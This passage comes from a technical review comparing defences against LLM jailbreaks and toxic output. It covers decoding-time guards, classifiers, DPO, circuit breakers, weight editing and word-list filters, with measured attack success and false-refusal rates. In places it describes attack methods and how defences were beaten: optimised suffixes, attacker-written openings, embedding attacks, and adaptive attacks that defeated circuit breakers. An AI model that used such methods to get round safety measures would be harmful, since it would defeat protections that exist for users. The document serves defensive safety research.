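2. For each new token, the software computes a risk score, $r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}$, where each $d$ is the distance from the current hidden state to the centre of that group. The distance takes into account how widely the group is spread. A higher score means that the answer is moving towards the harmful group.
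3. The software averages the scores across layers and recent tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer.
4. A language model reads the prompt and the partial answer and decides whether they are safe. If they are, the software resets the score and generation continues. Otherwise it ends the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 attacks on four small open-weight models, using GPT-4o to identify harmful answers. Average attack success fell from 52–75% to 2–10%. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest harm rating, so these figures leave out milder failures.

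A text classifier did almost as well at blocking attacks. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that checked only the prompts, reduced average success to between 7% and 9%. TrajGuard's advantage was in cost and false refusals, which Liu and colleagues measured on Vicuna:

| Defence | Added time per token | Increase in false refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.5 ms | 8.4 points |
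| Qwen3Guard | 42.8 ms | 12.4 points |
| TrajGuard | 5.2 ms | 1.5 points |

Vicuna already refused 37% of these safe questions without a defence, so even a small increase leaves many users frustrated. The judge in step 4 is needed to keep the increase small. When the risk score decided alone, false refusals rose by 18.4 points. The judge needs to run only about six times per hundred ordinary requests.

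TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after about 86 for the nested-fiction attack. If the service displays text immediately, the user will already have seen those tokens. A developer could delay the text by a few seconds, but would lose some of the benefit of streaming.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic developed for commercial use, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the output as the model produces it. Anthropic generates artificial training examples for them from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible kinds of content. To respond to a new threat, it can edit the description, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This takes more work than adding a word to a ban list, but the new rule can cover a whole topic rather than specific words.

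The two classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier can catch a harmful answer even if the attacker disguised the question, and the input classifier screens for attempts to get around the output classifier. The training data includes many harmless inputs and outputs to keep false refusals low.

Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), extends the output classifier's input to include the conversation that led to the answer. This "exchange classifier" is meant to defend against attackers who disguise the output. An answer like "use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous, depending on the question.

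The newer system also adds probes, detectors that read the model's internal values. It saves computing power by sending only suspicious content to a more computationally demanding classifier, much as TrajGuard runs its judge only after an alarm. OpenAI has described a similar arrangement, in which a fast first classifier checks only whether content is related to biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that the newer system robustly protects against universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work for many harmful requests, while keeping false positives and computing use within the limits a commercial service requires.

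### How much these methods owe to safety training

Almost all of these defences depend on weights that someone has trained for safety. SafeDecoding, for example, trains its expert on the original model's own refusals. Dolphin wrote so few refusals that Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests before they could collect enough for training. SafeDecoding then worked much less well on Dolphin than on the other models and did not stop the nested-fiction attack at all.

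D-STT depends even more directly on learned refusals. Gu and colleagues tested this by forcing Vicuna to begin its responses with "Hi", which could open either a refusal or an answer. An attack that succeeded 88% of the time without a defence succeeded 46% of the time with "Hi" and 6% with the usual refusal openings. So about half of the reduction comes from disrupting the attacker's preferred opening, and the other half comes from refusal behaviour the model learned in safety training.

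Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard "training-free" because it needs no additional training, but in their main tests the protected model also acts as the judge, so its judgments rely on its existing safety training. When the researchers instead used a version of Qwen3Guard trained on disguised requests as the judge, the success rate of attacks written in cipher fell from 10–19% to 4–10%.

This dependence weakens the claim that guided decoding is an alternative to safety training, but it doesn't make the decoding step redundant. When SafeDecoding's expert ran alone, it refused so many ordinary requests that Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 3.46. It was also less safe, with 18% of PAIR attacks succeeding against the expert alone, compared with 4% against the full SafeDecoding method. Some versions of SafeAligner's sentinel also lost nearly half of their general ability when used alone.

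SSD allows a more direct comparison because Wang and colleagues also gave the large models the same training as the small expert. The table shows the success rate of attacks with ten-token openings and the GSM8K score.

| Model and defence | Attack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B, no defence | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, direct training | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, SSD | 3.6% | 13.7% |
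| Vicuna 7B, no defence | 68.2% | 24.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, direct training | 20.6% | 11.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, SSD | 10.9% | 22.4% |

Direct training was slightly safer on Llama-2-chat, but SSD was safer on Vicuna and preserved far more of that model's mathematical ability. The best explanation is that training changes the model for every request, while guided decoding can apply a cautious expert mainly when its predictions differ from the original model's. A developer can therefore train the expert harder than would be acceptable for the model that serves users.

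### Tests against attackers who know the defence

The optimised attacks in the SafeDecoding study targeted the underlying models, not the defence. Xu and colleagues expect attacks designed against SafeDecoding itself, and suggest choosing $\alpha$ and the number of guided tokens at random to make these harder, but they did not test this. The attack with a harmful opening later exploited the two-token limit, and random settings would probably not help if guidance still ended after a few tokens.

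Gu and colleagues tested attacks designed for D-STT. One added instructions to the prompt to steer the model away from a refusal after the forced first word. It succeeded 32% of the time on undefended Vicuna but never with D-STT. In a stronger test, the attacker knew answers would start with "I" and used an automated search to find a suffix that would make the model continue with "am happy to help". None of these attacks produced a harmful answer on any of the four models. In one example, Llama-2-chat wrote that it was happy to help and then refused anyway.

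Those results are encouraging but limited. The stronger test used only 20 prompts, and no successes in 20 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also optimised the suffixes on Llama-2-chat and reused them on the other three models, so those three were never tested against attacks made specifically for them. Neither test let the attacker write the opening of the answer.

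Gu and colleagues suggest that D-STT held up because agreeable openings that start with "I" override safety training less effectively than those starting with "Sure". That explanation fits the Llama-2-chat example. But an attacker could search for a different continuation after "I", and the disguised code-editing request had already produced one without targeting D-STT.

TrajGuard has not passed this kind of test either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could, in theory, search for prompts that keep the hidden states in the harmless region, and they call this an open challenge. The second-stage judge would not help then, because it runs only after the risk score raises an alarm.

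Anthropic tested its first classifiers with thousands of hours of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. The testers could change tactics as they went, which is much closer to a real attack than a fixed set of prompts. Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers++* proposes further work on both approaches. It suggests feeding the classifiers' signals directly into the choice of tokens, which would turn the detector into a form of guided decoding, and training the model to resist attempts to disguise its output.

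## The case for training safety into the weights

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can my dog have chocolate?" A safe answer is "No, chocolate is bad for dogs", and an unsafe one is "Yes, chocolate is fine in small amounts." Banning "chocolate" would affect both answers, while banning "Yes" would still let the model write "Sure, a little won't hurt." Neither ban changes the weights, which would still make the bad advice more likely, so the decoder would have to block it in one wording after another.

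Supporters of safety training want to change the weights so that the model gives a safe answer instead of a harmful one. They also expect the training to cover wordings that nobody thought to ban. This is harder to establish, because standard training methods use a finite set of examples, and any effect beyond them depends on how the model generalises.

### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the RLHF goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best possible solution is

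$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids this by comparing two responses to the same prompt. It assumes that the chance of people preferring one of them depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels out of that difference. The result is a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

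$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log R(y_w) - \beta \log R(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad R(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred response to the prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response.
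- $R(y)$ is the ratio of these two probabilities, which shows how much more or less likely the response has become.
- $\beta$ is the penalty strength from the RLHF goal.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

Suppose we pair the two answers about chocolate, the reference model gives the safe one a probability of 1% and the unsafe one 4%, and $\beta$ is 1. Real responses have much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. The table shows the starting point and two ways training could reduce the loss.

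| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.118 |
| Outcome B | 0.5% | 0.25% | 99.25% | 0.118 |

Before training, the model gives each answer the same probability as the reference does, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. In outcome A, the safe answer's probability has doubled and the unsafe answer's has fallen to a quarter, so the ratio of safe to unsafe has risen by a factor of 8 and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{8}{9} = 0.118$. In outcome B, both answers have become less likely, but the ratio has risen by the same factor, so the loss is the same.

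Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model ranks the pair. In the example, this weight falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/9 when the loss reaches 0.118. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

The loss scores each response as a whole. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and no term identifies which token made an answer bad. "Chocolate" appears in both answers, so training can make the word more likely after "No" and less likely after "Yes".

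### Why the training can spread to other wordings

"Sure, a little won't hurt" appears nowhere in the pair, so the loss has no term for it. It can still lose probability, because the same weights produce every answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. After one small training step on a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

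$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ describes how the loss depends on the logits for the training example, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight change that shifts the logits for $x$ also shifts those for $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the shifted logits into log probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, the training step has almost no effect on the model's output for $x'$.

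The formula describes a single prediction, and the paper applies it to the first token of a response. The same reasoning applies to later tokens, since each is predicted from the prompt and the text so far. Paraphrases of a rejected answer will often become less likely too, because the model processes similar texts in similar ways. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and the effect can also spread too far and cause false refusals, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the formula to study.

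Outcome B, in which all of the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, is a further difficulty. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where that probability goes by training small models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

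Their explanation is geometric. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The training step pushes the model in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

The same thing can happen in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used this kind of training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

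Later studies have found the same weakness in the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) concludes that when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, that probability shifts towards responses unlike those in the training data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that on Pythia-410M, a small research model, probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about. This does little harm if those outputs are safe, but if the model already tends to give bad advice, DPO may make a different version of that advice more likely.

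### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues train the model's hidden states instead of its choice between answers. They reason that attackers can elicit a harmful answer with many different prompts, but the model must enter similar internal states each time it writes one. A defence that disrupts those states would not need to anticipate the prompts.

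The method starts with two collections of text. One contains harmful material, and the other contains ordinary conversations. The software keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds small trainable modules to a second copy. It then runs each text through both copies and compares their hidden states, $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$, using a different loss for each collection:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

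The cosine is 1 when two sets of hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore pushes the new states on harmful text away from the original ones until the two are at right angles. The second loss keeps the states on ordinary text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

Llama-3 needed special treatment because it already refused most harmful requests. Training text that included those requests might not have produced the harmful states, so Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the requests and keep only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the ordinary collection so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

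The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The adversarially trained version of Mistral was trained on optimised suffixes, the attack in the third row.

| | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Prompt revised by a second model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
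| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacker writes the opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attacker optimises the input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against the attack used in its training, but much worse against most of the others. It also reduced Mistral's MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 6.00, while circuit breakers reduced it only to 7.53. Circuit breakers also worked well when the attacker wrote the opening of the model's response, an attack that SafeDecoding could not stop.

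But circuit breakers support only part of the case for training. The loss pushes the model's hidden states away from those that lead to harmful output, but it doesn't train the model to give a better answer, so the model may produce incoherent text instead. Zou and colleagues suggest that a system could detect this, stop the generation and show the user an explanation.

They also tested a detector as an alternative to changing the weights. They trained a small neural network on the same two collections to recognise harmful hidden states, and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever the detector flagged a token. At similar rates of false refusal, the average attack success rate across five kinds of test on Mistral was 14.3% with the detector and 11.2% with circuit breakers. On Llama-3 it was 6.8% and 3.1%. The detector did better on Mistral in two of the tests, including the one with optimised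 embeddings.

Training the weights had an advantage, but a detector that leaves them unchanged provided most of the same improvement. The comparison somewhat favoured the detector, because the attacks did not target it.

The early results also overstated how well circuit breakers resist the most demanding attacks. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to the optimised-embedding attack and repeated the test, and the attack succeeded every time. It requires access to the weights and replaces the prompt with numbers that need not correspond to any words, so the result is weak evidence about what users of a commercial chatbot could do. But it shows that the harmful answers were still in the model and that the right input could bring them out.

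### SafeLLM

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, try to find the parts of the model that produce harmful words and edit them directly. They work on the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position in the text separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

in which each $v_i$ is a stored list of numbers and $m_i$ depends on the text so far. Each component makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. SafeLLM uses this structure in four steps:

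1. The model answers a prompt. A score combines an external classifier's judgement of the answer with the model's own judgement, and the software continues only if the score exceeds a threshold.
2. For each token in the answer, the software estimates how strongly the feed-forward components promoted it, and selects the token with the highest score.
3. It switches off the feed-forward output of each layer in turn, to find the layer that contributes most to that token's probability.
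4. It changes that layer's output weights $W$ by an amount $\Delta$, chosen to solve

$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert (W+\Delta)K_h - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c \rVert \le \theta \lVert K_c \rVert$$

$K_h$ contains the layer's inputs in the harmful context, and $V$ contains the outputs it should produce there. $K_c$ contains inputs from benign text, and $\theta$ limits how much the edit may disturb them. The problem has an explicit solution, so calculating the edit doesn't require a long training run. In practice, Li and colleagues edit several of the most influential layers.

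SafeLLM's edit works much like a token ban that applies only in certain contexts. In one harmful answer, it reduced the probability of the word "viruses" from 54% to 0.0002%. Getting the same reduction with a logit bias would take a bias of about −13 at that position. The edited model could still explain what a computer virus is.

Li and colleagues took their training questions from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes and hand-written prompts. The table shows the attack success rate on questions from StrongReject, another benchmark.

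| Model | No defence | Supervised training | DPO | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.7% | 66.1% | 21.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 84.1% | 71.5% | 24.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.0% | 39.1% | 14.5% | 6.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. DPO raised Vicuna's perplexity on harmful text from about 17 to about 870,000, but more than a fifth of the jailbreaks still worked. DPO probably made the known harmful wordings almost impossible for the model to generate but left other harmful wordings available. SafeLLM did better, but it did not stop every jailbreak.

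Three related methods for removing harmful knowledge did about as well as SafeLLM. In each jailbreak test, the best alternative came within one percentage point of it. On Llama-2-chat, for example, the Safe Unlearning method had an attack success rate of 6.9% against SafeLLM's 7.9%, although Li and colleagues state that SafeLLM had the lowest rate in every combination.

The study also does not compare SafeLLM with a defence that acts on the output. This would have been easy to include, because the classifier that SafeLLM uses to find harmful answers could have served as a filter. The results therefore show that SafeLLM is better than ordinary DPO, but not that editing the weights is better than blocking the same answers during or after generation.

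Stronger edits blocked more attacks but weakened general ability. On Vicuna, a loose limit of $\theta = 0.5$ reduced attack success on the training questions from 84.1% to 1.3%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 66.6% to 45.8%. With a limit adjusted to the model, attack success was 2.2% and the win rate was 69.2%.

The method also assumes that harmful output comes from a few parts of the network that the software can find. Beniwal and Singh (2026) tested this in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* on five models with one to three billion parameters. The layers most associated with toxic text were near the beginning in TinyLlama and near the end in Llama-3.2-3B, and they included attention layers, which SafeLLM does not edit. A fixed choice of layers to edit therefore wouldn't work across models, although SafeLLM searches for the relevant layer each time.

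The results still support editing the feed-forward layers. Doing so reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing only the attention layers increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, according to the same safety classifier.

### UniDetox and DExperts

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether it is better to intervene in the weights. The paper compares its own training method with DExperts, a guided decoding method from 2021. Both methods rely on a "toxic model", a copy of a language model given extra training on hate speech.

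DExperts uses the toxic model while the protected model is writing. For each possible next token it calculates

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{base}} - \beta \log p_{\text{toxic}}$$

and samples the token using these values as scores. Tokens that the toxic model favours more than the base model does become less likely, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the effect.

UniDetox uses a similar contrast to generate training data. It samples text to which the base model assigns much higher probability than the toxic model does, excluding tokens that are improbable under the base model, and trains the target model on 640 of these passages. Lu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this training moves the weights in the opposite direction from the toxic training. They generated the passages with GPT-2 XL alone and reused them for three larger models. DExperts needed a separate toxic model for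 each model.

The toxic models were trained on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The tests covered those four subjects and disability, which was not in the toxic models' training data. The table shows how often Perspective API rated at least one of a model's 25 continuations toxic. The first figure in each cell is for the four training subjects and the second is for disability.

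| Model | No defence | DExperts | UniDetox, higher learning rate | UniDetox, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% / 26% | 37% / 21% | 25% / 16% | 30% / 18% |
| OPT-6.7B | 68% / 67% | 44% / 41% | 13% / 6% | 37% / 28% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% / 35% | 11% / 7% | 17% / 10% | 20% / 13% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 42% / 27% | 26% / 14% | 14% / 9% | 35% / 20% |

UniDetox with the higher learning rate produced the least toxic text on three of the four models. DExperts produced the least toxic text on Falcon-7B and also beat UniDetox with the lower learning rate on LLaMA2-7B. A second toxicity classifier gave the same ranking for these two models.

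DExperts made Falcon-7B's text less fluent. The text's perplexity, measured with LLaMA2-7B, was 28.7, compared with 10.7 for the undefended model and 7.9 for UniDetox at the higher learning rate. But low perplexity can also indicate repetitive text, and UniDetox did make the text less varied. UniDetox also reduced general knowledge more than DExperts did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, LLaMA2-7B scored 41.7% without a defence, 39.7% with DExperts and 36.3% with UniDetox at the higher rate.

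The tuning procedure may have limited how much DExperts reduced toxicity. For each model, Lu and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept perplexity within 10% of UniDetox's worst figure. For GPT-2 XL, that was a $\beta$ of only 0.1, compared with 1.5 or more for the other models. A developer willing to accept clumsier text could have reduced toxicity further.

UniDetox and DExperts both worked about as well on disability as on the subjects in the training data. On LLaMA2-7B, UniDetox cut the toxicity rate by two thirds in both cases, while DExperts cut it by 38% on the training subjects and 48% on disability. This weakens the claim that only changes to the weights can generalise beyond a list. The toxic model used by DExperts had learned something general about hateful text, and DExperts could apply it without changing the protected model.

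The results also show that more training is not always safer. LLaMA2-7B-chat, which had already received safety training, produced toxic text on 39% of the familiar prompts, as measured by the second classifier. After UniDetox at the lower learning rate, this rose to 44%. At the higher learning rate, toxicity on disability prompts fell from 26% to 13%, but the MMLU score dropped from 43.4% to 36.3%.

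### How supporters answer the lack of a guarantee

Supporters of safety training generally accept that its generalisation is learned and that no proof shows it covers every wording. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues listed the method's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as an open question. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, and found that protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data. They tested chatbots only on single requests, not long conversations. Li and colleagues attribute SafeLLM's success on new questions partly to the wording and structure those questions often share with the training questions.

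One fix is to choose better training data. Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar the model's hidden states are for the two responses in a pair. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the collapse in Llama-3's refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) instead proposes training the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO begins, so that the rejected response starts out less improbable and other responses lose probability more slowly. Filtering harmful material out of the original training data would go further, because the model would have less to suppress.

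These measures address known failures, but a developer still has to find new ones by testing. DPO scored perfectly on ordinary questions about "purple" but failed against an optimised suffix. Better pairs would also do little if training changed only the first few tokens of an answer, so this argument depends heavily on how far into the answer the effect of training extends.

Zou and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, circuit breakers, which only need examples of the outputs that the developer wants to prevent. Adversarial training, by contrast, has to anticipate attacks. This gives circuit breakers an advantage, because new jailbreaks appear constantly while the kinds of harm change more slowly. The examples still have to represent each kind of harm well, and the results by category suggest that protection is weaker for harms the examples cover poorly.

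Supporters can also point out that a ban guarantees only that certain words won't appear, when a user who asks about chocolate needs correct advice, however it is worded. A developer can combine the two methods. Zou and colleagues mention that their detector and circuit breakers could be layered as defences, and a string ban could run on the same model to block the few words that must never appear.

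## Whether harm can be written down as a list of tokens

In the terms of the Purple Problem, a complete string ban solves enforcement but not definition, because someone still has to identify the tokens that make text harmful.

### How researchers find harmful tokens

People write the simplest lists by hand. One widely used example, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", was first made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). A hand-made list covers only the words and spellings its compilers thought of, and it treats every use of a word alike.

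Researchers can also learn a list from labelled text. People mark the passages that make a comment toxic, and software scores each word $w$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in marked passages}}{\text{all occurrences of } w}$$

If "turnip" appears ten times in a forum and seven of those uses are insults, it scores 0.7. Words that score above a chosen threshold go on the list. But the scores apply only to that forum, and the same list would be useless on a gardening site.

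*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested a softer version of token banning called vocabulary shifting. It replaces the logits $z$ with $z + \beta W t$, where $W$ holds learned associations between each token and toxic or non-toxic text, $t$ encodes the direction to favour, and $\beta$ sets the strength. This is in effect a logit bias with values learned from data. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) objects that vocabulary shifting has the same problem as a word list, because it adjusts a token by the same amount in every context.

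A third method starts from a harm rating $H$ for a whole text $y$ and measures how far the rating falls when the software removes token $i$:

$$s_i = H(y) - H(y \text{ without token } i)$$

This uses the context, but the scores can mislead. Suppose $H$ is 1 for an insult or dangerous advice and 0 otherwise. Raisins are poisonous to dogs.

| Text | Rating | Token removed | New rating | Token's score |
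|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dog raisins | 1 | dog | 0 | 1 |
| Give the dog raisins | 1 | raisins | 0 | 1 |
| You silly, foolish man | 1 | silly | 1 | 0 |
| You silly, foolish man | 1 | foolish | 1 | 0 |
| Never give the dog raisins | 0 | Never | 1 | −1 |

"Dog" and "raisins" get the highest possible score, although neither belongs on a ban list. The two insulting words score zero because either one alone makes the sentence an insult. LIME, a standard tool for explaining classifiers, removes many combinations of words and fits a weighted sum to the ratings. This helps with the insult, but it still gives each word a single number that applies only to that sentence. SafeLLM's token tracing also picks out a token within one particular answer.

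*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on two collections of posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. One is HateXplain, which comes from Twitter and Gab, and the other comes from Civil Comments, a set of online comments. The table gives each method's F1 score on toxic posts, from 0 to 100. A method scores lower if it misses toxic passages or wrongly flags other text. "Other source" means the researchers trained the method on one collection and tested it on the other.

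| Method | HateXplain, same source | HateXplain, other source | Civil Comments, same source | Civil Comments, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing word list | 47.4 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| List learned from marked passages | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Word scores from a classifier, using LIME | 40.6 | 23.5 | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| Word scores from a classifier, using gradients | 54.0 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
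| Language model trained to mark passages | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |

The learned list did well on text from the collection it was learned from and much worse on the other collection. Existing word lists did best on the other collection because they had not been fitted to either one, but their scores were still below 50. The best list for HateXplain found 48% of the toxic text. The best one for Civil Comments found 74%, but less than half of what it flagged was toxic, and it flagged at least one word in 78% of the harmless comments.

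Some toxic comments contain no toxic passage. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that 485 of the 7,939 toxic comments in the Civil Comments training set had no marked passage. One of them reads "They are silver spoon parasites." Schouten and colleagues suggest that annotators may have disagreed about which words made such comments toxic, or may have agreed that no particular words did.

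### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of word bans with other methods. They collected about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue each one 25 times. They then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in several of the studies above.

The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The chance of a toxic output is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. The word filter set the probability of every word on the "Dirty, Naughty" list to zero.

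| Method | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Chance of toxic output, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Chance of toxic output, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.51 | 48% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 81% | 0.48 | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 80% | 0.46 | 39% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 49% | 0.32 | 17% |
| Continued pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 59% | 0.37 | 23% |
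| Continued pretraining with toxicity labels | 0.73 | 84% | 0.49 | 44% |

Vocabulary shifting adjusts every token, yet it did only slightly better than the word filter on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the other, so gaps in the filter's word list can't fully explain its small effect. A larger $\beta$ might have helped. Both methods treat a token the same way wherever it appears.

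The two most effective methods respond to context. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's hidden states during generation. Continued pretraining changes the weights by training the model further on the non-toxic part of a collection of about 150,000 documents. But changing the weights was not enough by itself. A model trained on text labelled as toxic or non-toxic, then prompted for the non-toxic kind, did little better than undefended GPT-2.

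PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues used a tenth of the prompts and drew only 10 continuations for each, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If the published figure doesn't account for this, a 49% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 independent tries could correspond to as much as 81% in 25.

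Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) later applied PPLM to a larger model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, and reduced the chance of toxic output on toxic prompts only from 87% to 76%. They reduced it to 31% with a simpler method, which sampled up to four continuations and used a separate toxicity classifier to choose an acceptable one.

GPT-2 had no safety training, so these rates do not describe current chatbots. But word filters were also weak on a newer model. In Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 experiment on Llama3-8B, banning listed words removed only a small part of the measured toxicity.

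### Missed harm and blocked innocent text

Word lists miss harm that comes from ordinary words in combination, as in "Give the dog raisins". *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs, 2021) observes that toxicity can come from whole expressions whose words are not toxic individually. Gehman and colleagues found that some innocent-looking prompts consistently led models to produce toxic text. Some of these prompts broke off partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of", and no operator could ban either of those words.

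Lists also block harmless uses of words. Banning "breast" would block the word in a recipe for roast chicken or a leaflet about cancer screening. Adding words to the list catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

Dodge and colleagues measured the second kind of error in C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models. The creators of C4 had deleted every page that contained any word on the "Dirty, Naughty" list, the same list that had little effect on GPT-2. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step and grouped a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

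The deletions also affected some groups of people more than others. The researchers estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model trained on tweets.

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

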